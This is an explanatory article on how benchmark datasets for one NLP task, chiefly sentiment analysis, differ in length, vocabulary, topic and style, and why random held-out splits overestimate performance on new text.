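# How Benchmark Datasets for the Same Task Differ in Style, Topic, Vocabulary and Length

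## What it means for two datasets of one task to differ

A benchmark dataset in natural language processing is a collection of texts with the right answers attached. Researchers use it to train and compare models. Most well-studied tasks have several. Sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion, has more than most. *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reported that Google's search engine for datasets listed over 100 sentiment datasets. The task is much the same across these datasets, but the texts are very different, and a model that does well on one dataset may do worse on another.

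Two of the best-known sentiment datasets hold film reviews. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, describe the reviews in SST-2 as "pithy expert" ones and those in IMDb as "full-length lay" ones. The two texts below are invented, one in the manner of each dataset, and both would carry the label "positive". The SST-2 text might read:

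> A lean, sly heist picture that trusts its actors and knows when to leave.

And the IMDb text:

> I nearly skipped this one because the trailer makes it look like every other robbery film of the last ten years, and the first half hour didn't change my mind. There's a long scene in a laundromat where nothing happens, and the music is so loud that my husband got up to check the speakers. But it's worth sticking with, because once the crew gets to the bank it turns into a completely different movie. The woman who plays the driver (I looked her up, and she was in some hospital show years ago) is terrific, and you really start to care whether she makes it home to her kid. I did guess who the traitor was, and the ending with the boat is a bit silly if you think about it. Still, I haven't had this much fun on a rainy Sunday in ages. It's not Shakespeare, but it's a good film to enjoy with some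 popcorn. I'd give it 8/10.

The critic's sentence only gives a verdict. The viewer criticizes the trailer, the pacing, the music and the ending, but still gives an 8 out of 10.

### Tasks, datasets and distributions

A *task* is the mapping a model must perform, in this case from a review to "positive" or "negative". A *dataset* is a finite sample of that mapping, made up of texts paired with their labels. Dataset builders normally set aside a *held-out split* for testing, usually chosen at random. Random selection means these examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a test on them is an *in-distribution test*. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) test* uses examples from a different distribution. One kind is the *cross-dataset test*, which trains a model on a *source dataset* and tests it on a *target dataset* that someone else built for the same task. Training today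 usually means *fine-tuning*, the further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples. *Few-shot prompting* has no training step, and the prompt instead includes a few labelled examples from the source dataset.

Two datasets differ, in the statistical sense, when they are sampled from different joint distributions P(X, Y), where X is the text and Y is the label. The joint distribution gives the probability of getting a particular text with a particular label when data is collected in a given way. Nobody can write this function down for film reviews, and a dataset is only a sample from it.

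That condition is too weak to be of much use by itself. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on the subject, gives the extreme case: swap every label in a two-class task, and only the distribution has changed, yet the two tasks now contradict each other. Two datasets of one task therefore have to share something, and roughly what they share is the meaning of the labels. Splitting the joint distribution into factors makes this precise. There are two ways to do it:

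P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(X) is the distribution of texts, and P(Y | X) is the probability of each label for a given text. P(Y) is how common each label is, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of texts with a given label. The thesis names three kinds of shift according to which of these factors changes.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to tell them apart in cartoons. The two invented reviews are an example from sentiment analysis. Their text is very different, but anyone who read both would call both positive, whichever dataset they came from.

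In *label shift*, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose a company trains a model on equal numbers of good and bad reviews, then runs it on a website where nine in ten reviews are good. The good reviews on the site read like those in training, but there are more of them. DynaSent, built by Potts and colleagues, is close to a real example. In the first of its two rounds of collection, 56% of the training sentences labeled positive, negative or neutral are neutral, compared with exactly a third of the test sentences, because its builders deliberately balanced the test classes. It is not pure label shift, because they also limited the test set to sentences on which at least four of five annotators agreed, which probably changes what a typical neutral sentence looks like.

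In *concept shift*, the texts stay the same but P(Y | X) changes. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test whether models generalise, gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Concept shift can also happen over time. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) mentions negative words that become slang for something good.

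An experiment by Potts and colleagues gives better evidence than single phrases. They relabelled part of SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, of which SST-2 is the two-class version. Five crowdworkers labelled each sentence as positive, negative, no sentiment or mixed. The sentences were identical, so P(X) could not have changed. Of the 444 sentences labelled positive in SST, 367 kept their label, and the negative ones kept theirs at about the same rate. Of the 229 labelled neutral, only 44 stayed neutral. The extra option accounts for some of this, since 39 sentences became "mixed" and the workers reached no majority on another 25. But 121, more than half, became positive or negative. Potts and colleagues suspect that SST's annotators had used the middle of the scale for mixed and uncertain sentiment as well as for no sentiment. "Neutral" therefore means something different in SST than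 in DynaSent, while "positive" and "negative" mean nearly the same in both.

The names of the shifts can be misleading because papers use them differently. Potts and colleagues call their finding "label shift", and *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the same term for the mascara example. Both mean a change in P(Y | X), which the thesis calls concept shift.

Which description fits also depends on how the labels were produced. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, covariate shift is the natural assumption where the input causes the label, and the thesis finds label shift most relevant where the label causes the input, as an illness causes its symptoms. SST fits the first case because annotators chose the labels after reading the text. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, showed annotators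 phrases from reviews in random order, and three people rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions. IMDb is closer to the second case, since a viewer's opinion of the film produces both the star rating and the review. One to four stars count as negative and seven to ten as positive. Reviews with ratings in between are excluded, which is why Stanford's download page for the dataset calls the reviews "highly polar". An IMDb label therefore records what the writer thought of the film, while an SST label records what readers thought a phrase expressed. The two will agree for most texts, but may differ for a wry sentence taken from an admiring review.

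Pure covariate shift between two real datasets is therefore an idealisation, though researchers generally assume it when they move a model between *domains*, which are loosely defined bodies of similar text. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* says that no precise definition of a domain exists and acknowledges that a change of domain may also change the labelling. It describes a partial remedy, which is to state the domain in each input. The inputs "it doesn't run (mascara)" and "it doesn't run (software)" are then different texts with one stable label each, so the concept shift becomes covariate shift. Full-length reviews usually contain this information already, but single sentences often do not, so datasets of short texts are probably more exposed to the problem.

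### Seven sentiment datasets compared

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, profiled seven sentiment datasets to choose some for a new benchmark. They converted the labels to three classes where the data allowed and discarded examples to balance the classes, so the counts below describe their processed versions, not the originals. They give no unit for average length, but the figures are consistent with word counts.

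| Dataset | Text | Classes | Training examples | Average length (training / test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews, 29 categories | 3 | 30,000 | 71.7 / 54.8 |
| DSC | Product reviews from Amazon, 24 categories | 2 | 92,244 | 132.3 / 130.1 |
| DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to mislead a model | 3 | 93,553 | 13.2 / 13.8 |
| IMDb | Film reviews by the public | 2 | 25,000 | 233.8 / 228.5 |
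| SemEval | Tweets | 3 | 6,000 | 19.4 / 19.6 |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes | 3 | 4,004 | 18.8 / 18.8 |
| Yelp | Reviews of restaurants and other businesses | 3 | 30,000 | 132.5 / 131.6 |

The average IMDb review is almost eighteen times as long as the average DynaSent item. Subject matter does not explain the gap, since SST and IMDb are both about films, yet IMDb's texts are on average twelve times as long. DynaSent and Yelp are even more closely related, because Potts and colleagues took the sentences of DynaSent's first round from Yelp reviews, but the average Yelp review is still ten times as long as the average DynaSent item. Datasets with similar average lengths can also contain different kinds of text. SST and SemEval differ by less than one word on average, though SST consists of extracts from film criticism and SemEval consists of tweets.

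In the Amazon row, average text length differs by 17 words between the training and test parts of the same dataset. Yuan and colleagues split the reviews at random but then kept exactly 10,000 per class for training, and they appear to have left the test part in its natural proportions. If reviews with different star ratings tend to differ in length, this difference in class proportions, P(Y), would be enough to change the average length.

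### Where the list of axes comes from

The usual list of properties on which such datasets vary goes back to two papers from 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues built a benchmark to test models against shifts in writing style, topic and vocabulary. They created some shifts by splitting one dataset by its metadata, such as Yelp reviews by whether the restaurant was American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese, and others by pairing two similar datasets, such as SST-2 and IMDb. *Our Evaluation Metric Needs an Update to Encourage Generalization* (Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues, 2020) used the same pair and added sentence length and number of sentences to the list. Grouping these two additions under length gives four properties: length, vocabulary, topic and writing style.

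The list is provisional, and neither paper tested whether it is complete or whether its items can vary separately. Mishra and colleagues give theirs in a single sentence of their discussion. Most comparisons in Hendrycks and colleagues' benchmark change several properties at once. For example, going from Italian to Japanese restaurants changes the topic and vocabulary but presumably has little effect on length and style, while going from SST-2 to IMDb keeps the topic and changes nearly everything else.

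*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) gives a more formal account of what the axes have in common. It divides the features of a text into two groups. Semantic features depend on the label; for example, "best" and "beautifully" appear more often in positive reviews. Background features, written φ_b, are independent of the label, so P(φ_b | Y) = P(φ_b). Between film reviews on IMDb and book reviews on Goodreads, the semantic features stay much the same, but "book" replaces "movie". The paper calls this *background shift* and classifies the differences between SST-2, IMDb and Yelp as such. Length, topic and style are mostly background features. Vocabulary includes both kinds, since some words express the reviewer's judgment. The account also assumes that the two groups of features are independent of each other. The mascara example violates this assumption, because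 whether "run" counts for or against a product depends on what the product is.

### Whether SST-2 and IMDb are out of distribution to each other

Researchers disagree about whether SST-2 and IMDb, a pair often used in the literature, are out-of-distribution (OOD) to each other. Hendrycks and colleagues train on one dataset, test on the other, and call the result OOD performance. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, use both datasets and state that the two "are not considered OOD to each other". Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, say that the answer depends on the definition. The two datasets differ greatly in text length, but both consist of film reviews with two sentiment labels. Chiang and Lee adopt the convention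 that any two different datasets are OOD to each other, to varying degrees. For a model trained on IMDb, for example, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic is further out of distribution than SST-2.

The two papers conflict largely because they have different purposes. Zhou and colleagues want a classifier to recognise inputs it should refuse, so they count an input as OOD only if its true label is not among those the model learned, as when a sentiment classifier receives a question about geography. An IMDb review does have a label that an SST-2 classifier knows, so the classifier need not refuse it. They accept that such a review comes from a different distribution, and call the difference "non-semantic shift". Hendrycks and colleagues study whether accuracy holds up under a change of distribution, such as the move from SST-2 to IMDb. Later in the same paper, when they test whether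 SST-2 classifiers can detect foreign inputs, they too leave IMDb out and use newsgroup posts and sentences from translation datasets.

SST-2 and IMDb certainly differ statistically. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a simple classifier trained on examples from both datasets told them apart perfectly using only which words each text contained. How much the difference matters is still an open question. Yuan and colleagues thought it too slight for a serious test, partly because a language model's numerical representations of the two datasets' meaning are similar, and models fine-tuned on one usually lose only a few points of accuracy on the other. Mishra and colleagues doubt that a clear boundary exists, and rank test examples by their similarity to the training data instead of sorting them into two categories. Ranking seems better, since a yes-or-no label discards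 information that a dataset builder needs.

Large language models add a further difficulty, because their pretraining text very likely includes film reviews of both kinds. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) observes that training on web-scale text has blurred the line between what is in distribution and what is not. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) had to construct a clear case, using a model trained only on machine-written stories with essentially no spelling mistakes and then putting typos into a controlled share of the words in its input. No one can set up a comparable test with a commercial model and film reviews. If such a model takes its prompt examples from SST-2 and its test questions from IMDb, we know there is a shift between the examples and the questions, but we usually don't know how far either is from the pretraining data.

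## Why a held-out test split misses the difference

A developer who has trained a sentiment classifier on SST-2 will normally judge it by its accuracy on SST-2's held-out split. That number is a good estimate of how often the model would be right about further sentences that someone collected, filtered and labelled in the same way. If f is the model and P_S is the joint distribution behind the source dataset, the held-out accuracy estimates

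A_S = the probability that f(X) = Y when (X, Y) comes from P_S

Accuracy on a target dataset is the same probability under another distribution, P_T. The held-out accuracy calculation uses no examples from P_T, so its result cannot depend on how much the two datasets differ.

A larger test set from the same source does not help, because it only measures accuracy on that source more precisely. For a model that is right 90% of the time on the source distribution, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 points with 1,000 test examples and 0.19 points with 100,000. If the same model is right only 84% of the time on IMDb, a user with IMDb reviews would still get an estimate near 90% from either test set.

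### What the two halves have in common

Shuffling a dataset and splitting it in two gives each part about the same mix of lengths, sources, topics and writers. In six of the seven sentiment datasets compared above, the average lengths of training and test texts are within 5% of each other. Near-duplicates can also end up in different parts. Larson and Shah (2026) point out in *Splytters* that a model can then score well by interpolating between training examples that resemble the test examples.

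Both halves also share accidental cues to the label. The invented IMDb review above ends with "I'd give it 8/10", and many real ones contain something similar. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, found numerical ratings in at least 12% of IMDb reviews, spread evenly over the training and test parts. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to 93% accuracy and computed how strongly each word influenced each prediction. They then grouped 2,500 test reviews that the model had classified as negative by their most influential words. In one group, containing about 5% of the reviews, those words were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2".

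*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) supports this with a different method, which searches for small edits that reverse a classifier's prediction. Among the smallest edits to IMDb reviews, those that changed the prediction from negative to positive tended to remove low ratings and insert high ones. When a review contains a score, a classifier may therefore ignore the rest of the text. This is reasonable on IMDb, because the label comes from the reviewer's star rating. But it helps little on SST-2, where a single sentence from a critic presumably seldom includes a score.

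The best-documented cues come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, a large inference dataset, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It predicted the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it reached 53.9%. It did almost as well (52.3%) on a second MultiNLI test set from genres outside the training data, presumably because workers wrote both sets under similar instructions.

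The workers had taken shortcuts. They often made a hypothesis false by using a word such as "nobody" or "no", and made one neutral, meaning possibly true, by adding a purpose or a reason, which lengthened it. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least twelve words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments, meaning they follow from the premise. Length therefore helps predict the label in SNLI, while in film reviews it is mostly a background feature.

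Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full inference models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The score on the hard examples probably exaggerates the model's weakness, because many of them contain cues that point to a wrong label, which is worse for a model than having no cues. Still, 86.5% was clearly too high an estimate of how well the model could do inference.

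More data of the same kind does not remove such cues. According to the theoretical analysis in *Competency Problems* (2021), any bias in how people collect examples makes statistically significant spurious correlations more likely as the dataset grows. Replacing the crowdworkers with language models does not remove the cues either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could predict labels from the hypotheses alone in machine-written datasets too. Classifiers trained on one language model's examples also did much better on other language models' examples than on SNLI, so two machine-written datasets may be less independent than they look.

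A cue in the data matters only if the model uses it, and here the evidence on sentiment is more reassuring. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns and kept those that correlated with a label. They then edited each pattern out of a sample of texts, without changing the right answer, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. On MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. On sentiment, BERT relied on none of the five patterns they could test in SST-2 and none of the eight in IMDb. They had expected this, because words that correlate with a positive label usually do so because they express a positive opinion, which is what the task measures. The sentiment result comes from a single training run and concerns individual word cues. The method cannot detect reliance on topic or style, because it needs patterns that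 a short program can check.

### When the same people write both halves

When a small group of people writes a dataset, they can leave traces that a random split also puts in both the training and test sets. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets for which they knew who wrote each example. One was OpenBookQA, a set of 5,457 multiple-choice science questions by 84 writers, one of whom wrote 24% of the questions. BERT could recognise that person's questions with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.8.

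Next, they tested BERT on examples written by people whose work was not in the training data. They used five groups of five less prolific writers, and compared the accuracy on each group with that on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups. On MultiNLI and on CommonsenseQA, another question-answering dataset, it was lower for only about half the groups.

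Geva and colleagues tested whether some people simply write harder questions. For the five most prolific writers in each dataset, they moved between 10% and 30% of a held-out writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on the two question-answering datasets, so the model had done worse because it was unfamiliar with the writer rather than because the questions were especially hard. On MultiNLI, accuracy barely changed. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test examples. For reviews, the equivalent would be to keep all of a reviewer's texts on the same side of the split.

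### The case for random splits

There is a good argument for random splits, but it concerns a different problem. Many benchmarks come with one fixed "standard" split that researchers use for years, and a new system may lead on it only because it suits that test set. Gorman and Bedrick (2019) examined this in *We need to talk about standard splits* for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. They took six taggers published between 2000 and 2018 and retrained them on *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated text. On the standard split, every difference between two taggers was statistically significant.

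They then repeated the comparison on twenty random splits. Most of the ranking held, but the Stanford tagger significantly outperformed LAPOS, another of the six, on only one split and scored below it on two. On OntoNotes, which contains much of the same text with new annotations, Stanford's lead was never significant, and LAPOS scored higher on fourteen splits. Gorman and Bedrick concluded that researchers should test a claimed improvement on many random splits. In a follow-up, Szymański and Gorman (2020) combined repeated splits of several datasets to estimate the probability that one model outperforms another.

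This is good advice for finding out whether one tagger's lead would hold on another sample from the same newspaper. It does not help predict how the tagger would do on a different newspaper, and Gorman and Bedrick's results suggest why. The taggers scored slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one, which Gorman and Bedrick attribute to shuffling the data sentence by sentence. In the standard split, "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training article and once in the test set. Shuffling puts sentences from such an article in both the training and test sets, so many of the rare words in the test set also appear in the training set.

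### Random splits, biased splits and new text

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) measured how far random splits overestimate performance on new text, using seven tasks and up to five kinds of test data for each. Besides standard and random splits, they made a length-based split, which puts roughly the longest 10% of sentences in the test set and the shorter ones in the training set. They also made an adversarial split, meant to push the training and test data as far apart as possible. They measured this separation with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability around. Finding the worst possible split is computationally intractable, so they instead picked a random example, put its nearest neighbours in the test set and trained on the rest.

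The fifth kind of test data was new text that any user would expect the model to handle. The tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* was tested on news from the Chinese agency Xinhua. Two tasks built on the Toronto Book Corpus used sentences from Project Gutenberg books, and the tweet and headline tasks used later material from the same sources. Translation quality estimation, which predicts how much correction a machine translation needs, used a second, unofficial test set.

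Raw scores on different test sets are hard to compare, so Søgaard and colleagues report error reduction:

r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

Here p_s is the system's performance and p_b is that of a baseline, which guesses at random or, for headline generation, copies the input sentence. A perfect system gets 1, and one no better than the baseline gets 0. In the table, only the quality estimation figures are prediction errors, for which lower is better.

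| Task | Standard | Random | Length-based | Adversarial | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word from a sentence's embedding | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline generation | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Emoji prediction | – | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
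| News classification | – | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Quality estimation (error) | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks. The tagger's score fell from 0.962 to 0.927, which means that the share of the baseline's error that remained almost doubled, from 3.8% to 7.3%. The largest fall, from 0.808 to 0.450, was in detecting whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. If half the sentences are intact, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy, those scores correspond to accuracies of about 90% and 73%.

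This optimism can also reverse the ranking of two models. Søgaard and colleagues removed the tagger's last layer, which chooses the tags of a sentence jointly instead of one at a time. The simpler tagger scored lower than the original on random splits (0.952 against 0.962) but significantly higher on the Xinhua text (0.930 against 0.927).

The length-based split still overestimated performance on the new text for five tasks, and the adversarial split did so for four, although both are designed to be difficult. A split can only rearrange examples already in the dataset. These come from the same newspapers, years and annotation project, and new text can differ in ways that none of them do. Reweighting the examples can make a rare kind of text more common, but it cannot add a kind that is missing. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption fails here, at least in the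 form that treats new data as a reweighted version of the old.

Time is one source of such differences. Søgaard and colleagues also trained one headline generator on articles from 1994 to 1998 and another on articles from 1999 to 2003, and tested both on articles from 2004. The generator trained on older articles scored 0.346 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the real headline, while the one trained on newer articles scored 0.413. Copying the input scored 0.302, so using training data from five years earlier removed more than half of the model's advantage over copying. This was partly because headline writers had increasingly dropped the dots from "U.S.".

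Biased splits can also err in the other direction. On emoji prediction, which uses tweets from a collection first built for sentiment classification, the adversarial split gave −0.040 and the new tweets gave 0.091. Over the seven tasks, biased splits were still a better guide to results on new text than random splits, with a mean squared difference about half as large or less, but they don't provide a lower bound.

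It is debatable how ordinary the new text was. Søgaard and colleagues checked the tagging data with a simple classifier based on frequent words. The classifier distinguished the Penn Treebank's development section from its test section with 64% accuracy, and from the Xinhua news with 69%, so the new text's vocabulary was not much further from the development section than the old test set's was. They acknowledge, however, that differences between annotators could explain the tagging result. Most Project Gutenberg books are old enough to be out of copyright, and their older prose may explain some of the trouble with swapped words.

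### Newer splitting methods

Researchers have since devised many other ways to split a dataset, and Larson and Shah's Python library Splytters collects 31 of them. Most work on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. Larson and Shah tested several methods on SST-2 with a simple linear classifier, which was 89.3% accurate on random splits. Accuracy fell by 29.1 points when the test half contained the sentences farthest from the average embedding of their class, and by 6.8 points when it consisted of whole clusters of similar sentences.

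A third method, called min-cut, splits a dataset so that the two halves have as little similarity as possible. On SST-2, it produced training sentences averaging 7.2 words and test sentences averaging 15.3. A classifier trained to tell the halves apart did so almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Sentiment accuracy still did not fall, because the sentiment classifier was about equally accurate on short and long sentences. On TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by type, the same method lowered accuracy by 36.1 points. A large difference between training and test text is therefore not enough to predict a loss of accuracy.

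Larson and Shah warn that having 31 splitting methods to choose from makes it easy to pick a split on which a model looks better or worse, and that the same method can divide the data differently if the embeddings come from another encoder. They recommend always reporting results on the random split alongside any other. Some researchers instead try to make the training and test sets as alike as possible. *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train-Test Splitting Methods* (2026) found that this helps little on large datasets, where random splits already produce similar sets, and that the choice of method matters more when data are scarce.

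There is no agreed replacement for the random split. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024 and concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the test. It also examines the checklists that authors complete for two major venues, the ACL's conferences on language processing and the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Both checklists cover details of the split, but not whether it was random or adversarial. None of the reviewed papers from 2022 to 2024 dealt with annotation artefacts. The subject seems to have become somewhat less prominent, although the review was not exhaustive and Ravuru and Srivastava's work shows that research on such cues continues.

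### Giving unfamiliar examples more weight

Another approach leaves the split alone and changes the score. Mishra and colleagues turn their similarity ranking into weights, with the most weight on the test examples least like the training set. They call the result the WOOD Score, short for "Weighting Out of Distribution". For each test example, they compute its semantic similarity S to every training example and keep the b% of training examples that are most similar to it. The weight of the test example is

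p = a / (sum of S over those training examples)

where a is a constant. The score is the sum of E_i · p_i over all test examples, where E_i is the model's result on example i. For accuracy, they use a simpler version with three groups:

W = A₁ + 2A₂ + 3A₃

A₁ is the accuracy on the test examples most similar to the training data, A₂ on the middle group and A₃ on the least similar. The formula as printed needs to be divided by the sum of the weights, 1 + 2 + 3, because otherwise a perfect model would score 6 instead of 1.

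Suppose a model gets 95%, 90% and 80% in three groups of equal size. Its ordinary accuracy is (95 + 90 + 80) / 3 = 88.3%. Its weighted accuracy is (95 + 2 × 90 + 3 × 80) / 6 = 85.8%. A second model with 88% in every group would score 88% on both measures, so it would rank below the first on ordinary accuracy but above it on weighted accuracy.

A later version of the work, *'Hardness' of Samples Need to be Quantified for a Reliable Evaluation System* (Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues, 2022), adds the normaliser but also counts each wrong answer as −1. The three groups then score 90, 80 and 60, and the weighted result is 71.7%. Most of the drop from ordinary accuracy comes from the penalty, since applying it without any similarity weights gives 76.7%. The penalty therefore partly explains why the WOOD Scores reported in the paper are well below ordinary accuracy.

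The method depends on dissimilar examples being harder. The 2020 experiments trained ten models on SST-2 and tested them on both SST-2 and IMDb. As similarity to the training data fell, BERT made more mistakes and was more confident in them. The 2022 paper trains on IMDb instead. It finds the expected pattern for the more modern models but not for all ten, and acknowledges that similarity sometimes fails to predict accuracy. Min-cut on SST-2 is a clear example. This kind of scheme would count some examples three times as much because of a difference that doesn't affect the model. The benchmark's builder can also raise or lower everyone's score by changing a and b, much as Larson and Shah's users can by choosing a split.

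Mishra and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. Even after reweighting, a dataset may not represent the writing styles, topics, vocabulary, sentence lengths and numbers of sentences found in other data. For example, giving more weight to the most unusual sentences in SST-2 does not add 230-word reviews to it. As a partial remedy, they suggest contrast sets, which are test examples made by small edits that usually change the correct label. They advise dataset creators to draw on other datasets for the same task when writing these examples.

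## Text length and number of sentences

Dataset descriptions usually give length as an average number of words per text. That figure merges two properties that Mishra and colleagues list separately:

words per text = sentences per text × words per sentence

The equation is exact for a whole dataset if "words per sentence" means all the words divided by all the sentences. Suppose the reviews in one dataset have 4 sentences of 30 words on average, and those in another have 15 sentences of 8 words. Both datasets average 120 words per review. A model moved from the first dataset to the second has to process simpler sentences but combine information from almost four times as many. If a developer cuts every review to 60 words, each review keeps about two sentences in the first dataset and seven or eight in the second.

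IMDb reviews are longer than SST texts almost entirely because they contain more sentences. *Deep Multi-Instance Transfer Learning* (2014) reports 311,919 sentences in IMDb's 25,000 labelled training reviews, or 12.5 per review. Dividing Yuan and colleagues' average of 234 words per review by 12.5 gives 18.7 words per sentence, and the average SST text, a single sentence, has 18.8. The two counts come from different software, so the match is probably closer than it should be, but IMDb's sentences are clearly not much longer than SST's. Similarly, within review datasets, negative reviews can be much longer than positive ones, but their sentences are about the same length, according to *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021).

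### How length affects a classifier

BERT and similar models accept at most 512 tokens (words or word fragments), and software usually discards the rest. This could matter for reviews, since many writers save their verdict for the end. It matters less for some other tasks, such as sorting laws by topic, since a law's subject is usually clear from its opening. In *Beyond Token Limits*, Sebők, Kovács and colleagues (2025) trained models to sort speeches, laws and news reports into policy topics. Every document in their truncation test had at least 512 tokens, but a model given only the first 512 did about as well as one given up to 2,048.

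Training on short texts can also leave a model poorly trained for later positions. BERT learns a vector for each of the 512 positions in its input. Pretraining covers all of them, but fine-tuning on SST provides almost no examples of sentiment beyond the first few dozen.

Longer reviews also tend to contain more opinions, which the classifier has to weigh. *Deep Multi-Instance Transfer Learning* gives the example of an IMDb review rated 8/10 for which counting positive and negative sentences would give the wrong answer. In *Distilling Fine-grained Sentiment Understanding from Large Language Models* (2024), human raters judged how well three models, now long superseded, picked out the individual opinions in a review, and the scores were lower for longer reviews. A single sentence can also contain conflicting opinions. In the patient feedback that *Mixed Feelings* (2025) analysed, sentences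 with mixed sentiment averaged 22.3 tokens, compared with 12.5 for positive and 17.0 for negative ones.

Very short texts have the opposite problem, because they may not contain enough information. The amount needed depends on the task. *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities* (2026) tested how well language models could guess writers' native language from their English, and accuracy often rose steeply between 50 and 150 words. Classifying sentiment seems to require less text. In *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities* (2025), overall accuracy on reviews was fairly stable across lengths, although it varied more for individual labels, especially for short negative reviews.

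### Translation models trained on one range of lengths

Models that generate text show the most striking failures on unfamiliar lengths. In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) trained small Transformers from scratch on sequences from a narrow range of lengths, then tested them on other lengths. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.

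Their first experiment used strings of two characters, such as 0 and 1. Six models were each trained on one operation, such as copying a string, reversing it or removing its last character, using 28,000 strings of 11 to 15 characters. On new strings of the same lengths, five of the models made no mistakes, and the one that reversed strings was right 84.4% of the time. On strings of 16 to 20 characters, all six got every answer wrong. Accuracy also fell on strings of up to 10 characters, to 62.6% for copying and 0.1% for removing the last character. The models had evidently not learned the operations themselves, which are the same at any length.

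In the second experiment, on English-to-Czech translation, Variš and Bojar grouped the training sentences by the number of tokens in the Czech version (1–10, 11–20 and so on up to 71–80) and trained a separate model on each group. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. On test sentences of any given length, the model trained on that length scored highest, and scores fell as the difference in length between training and test sentences grew.

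The main cause was that the models produced translations of the length they had seen in training. For the shortest test sentences, the model trained on the longest ones wrote up to ten times as much as the human translator. In one test sentence, a company does not collect its mail and closed its headquarters in Žižkov, a district of Prague, more than six years ago. The model trained on the shortest sentences left out both the district and the date. The one trained on sentences of 51 to 60 tokens translated nearly everything twice.

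The comparison is complicated by the amount of training data, since the group with the shortest sentences had 30.9 million sentence pairs and the group with the longest had 0.4 million. Variš and Bojar also built long training examples by joining short ones, which gives some idea of how much length itself matters. Training on examples of 51 to 60 tokens made from two or three medium-length sentences worked about as well on long test sentences as training on real sentences of that length. Examples made from about six very short sentences did worse once the test sentences exceeded 40 tokens, possibly because related words in the training examples were never more than ten tokens apart.

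Their other remedies did not help. A single model trained on all lengths scored 19.1 BLEU. Sending each sentence to a model trained only on its length group scored 18.9, a difference within the margin of error. Fine-tuning the general model separately for each group lowered the score to 17.1, and adding a length label to every input lowered it to 16.7. They grouped sentences by the length of the English input in these tests. That grouping had also made the original effect less clear, which supports their view that output length is what matters.

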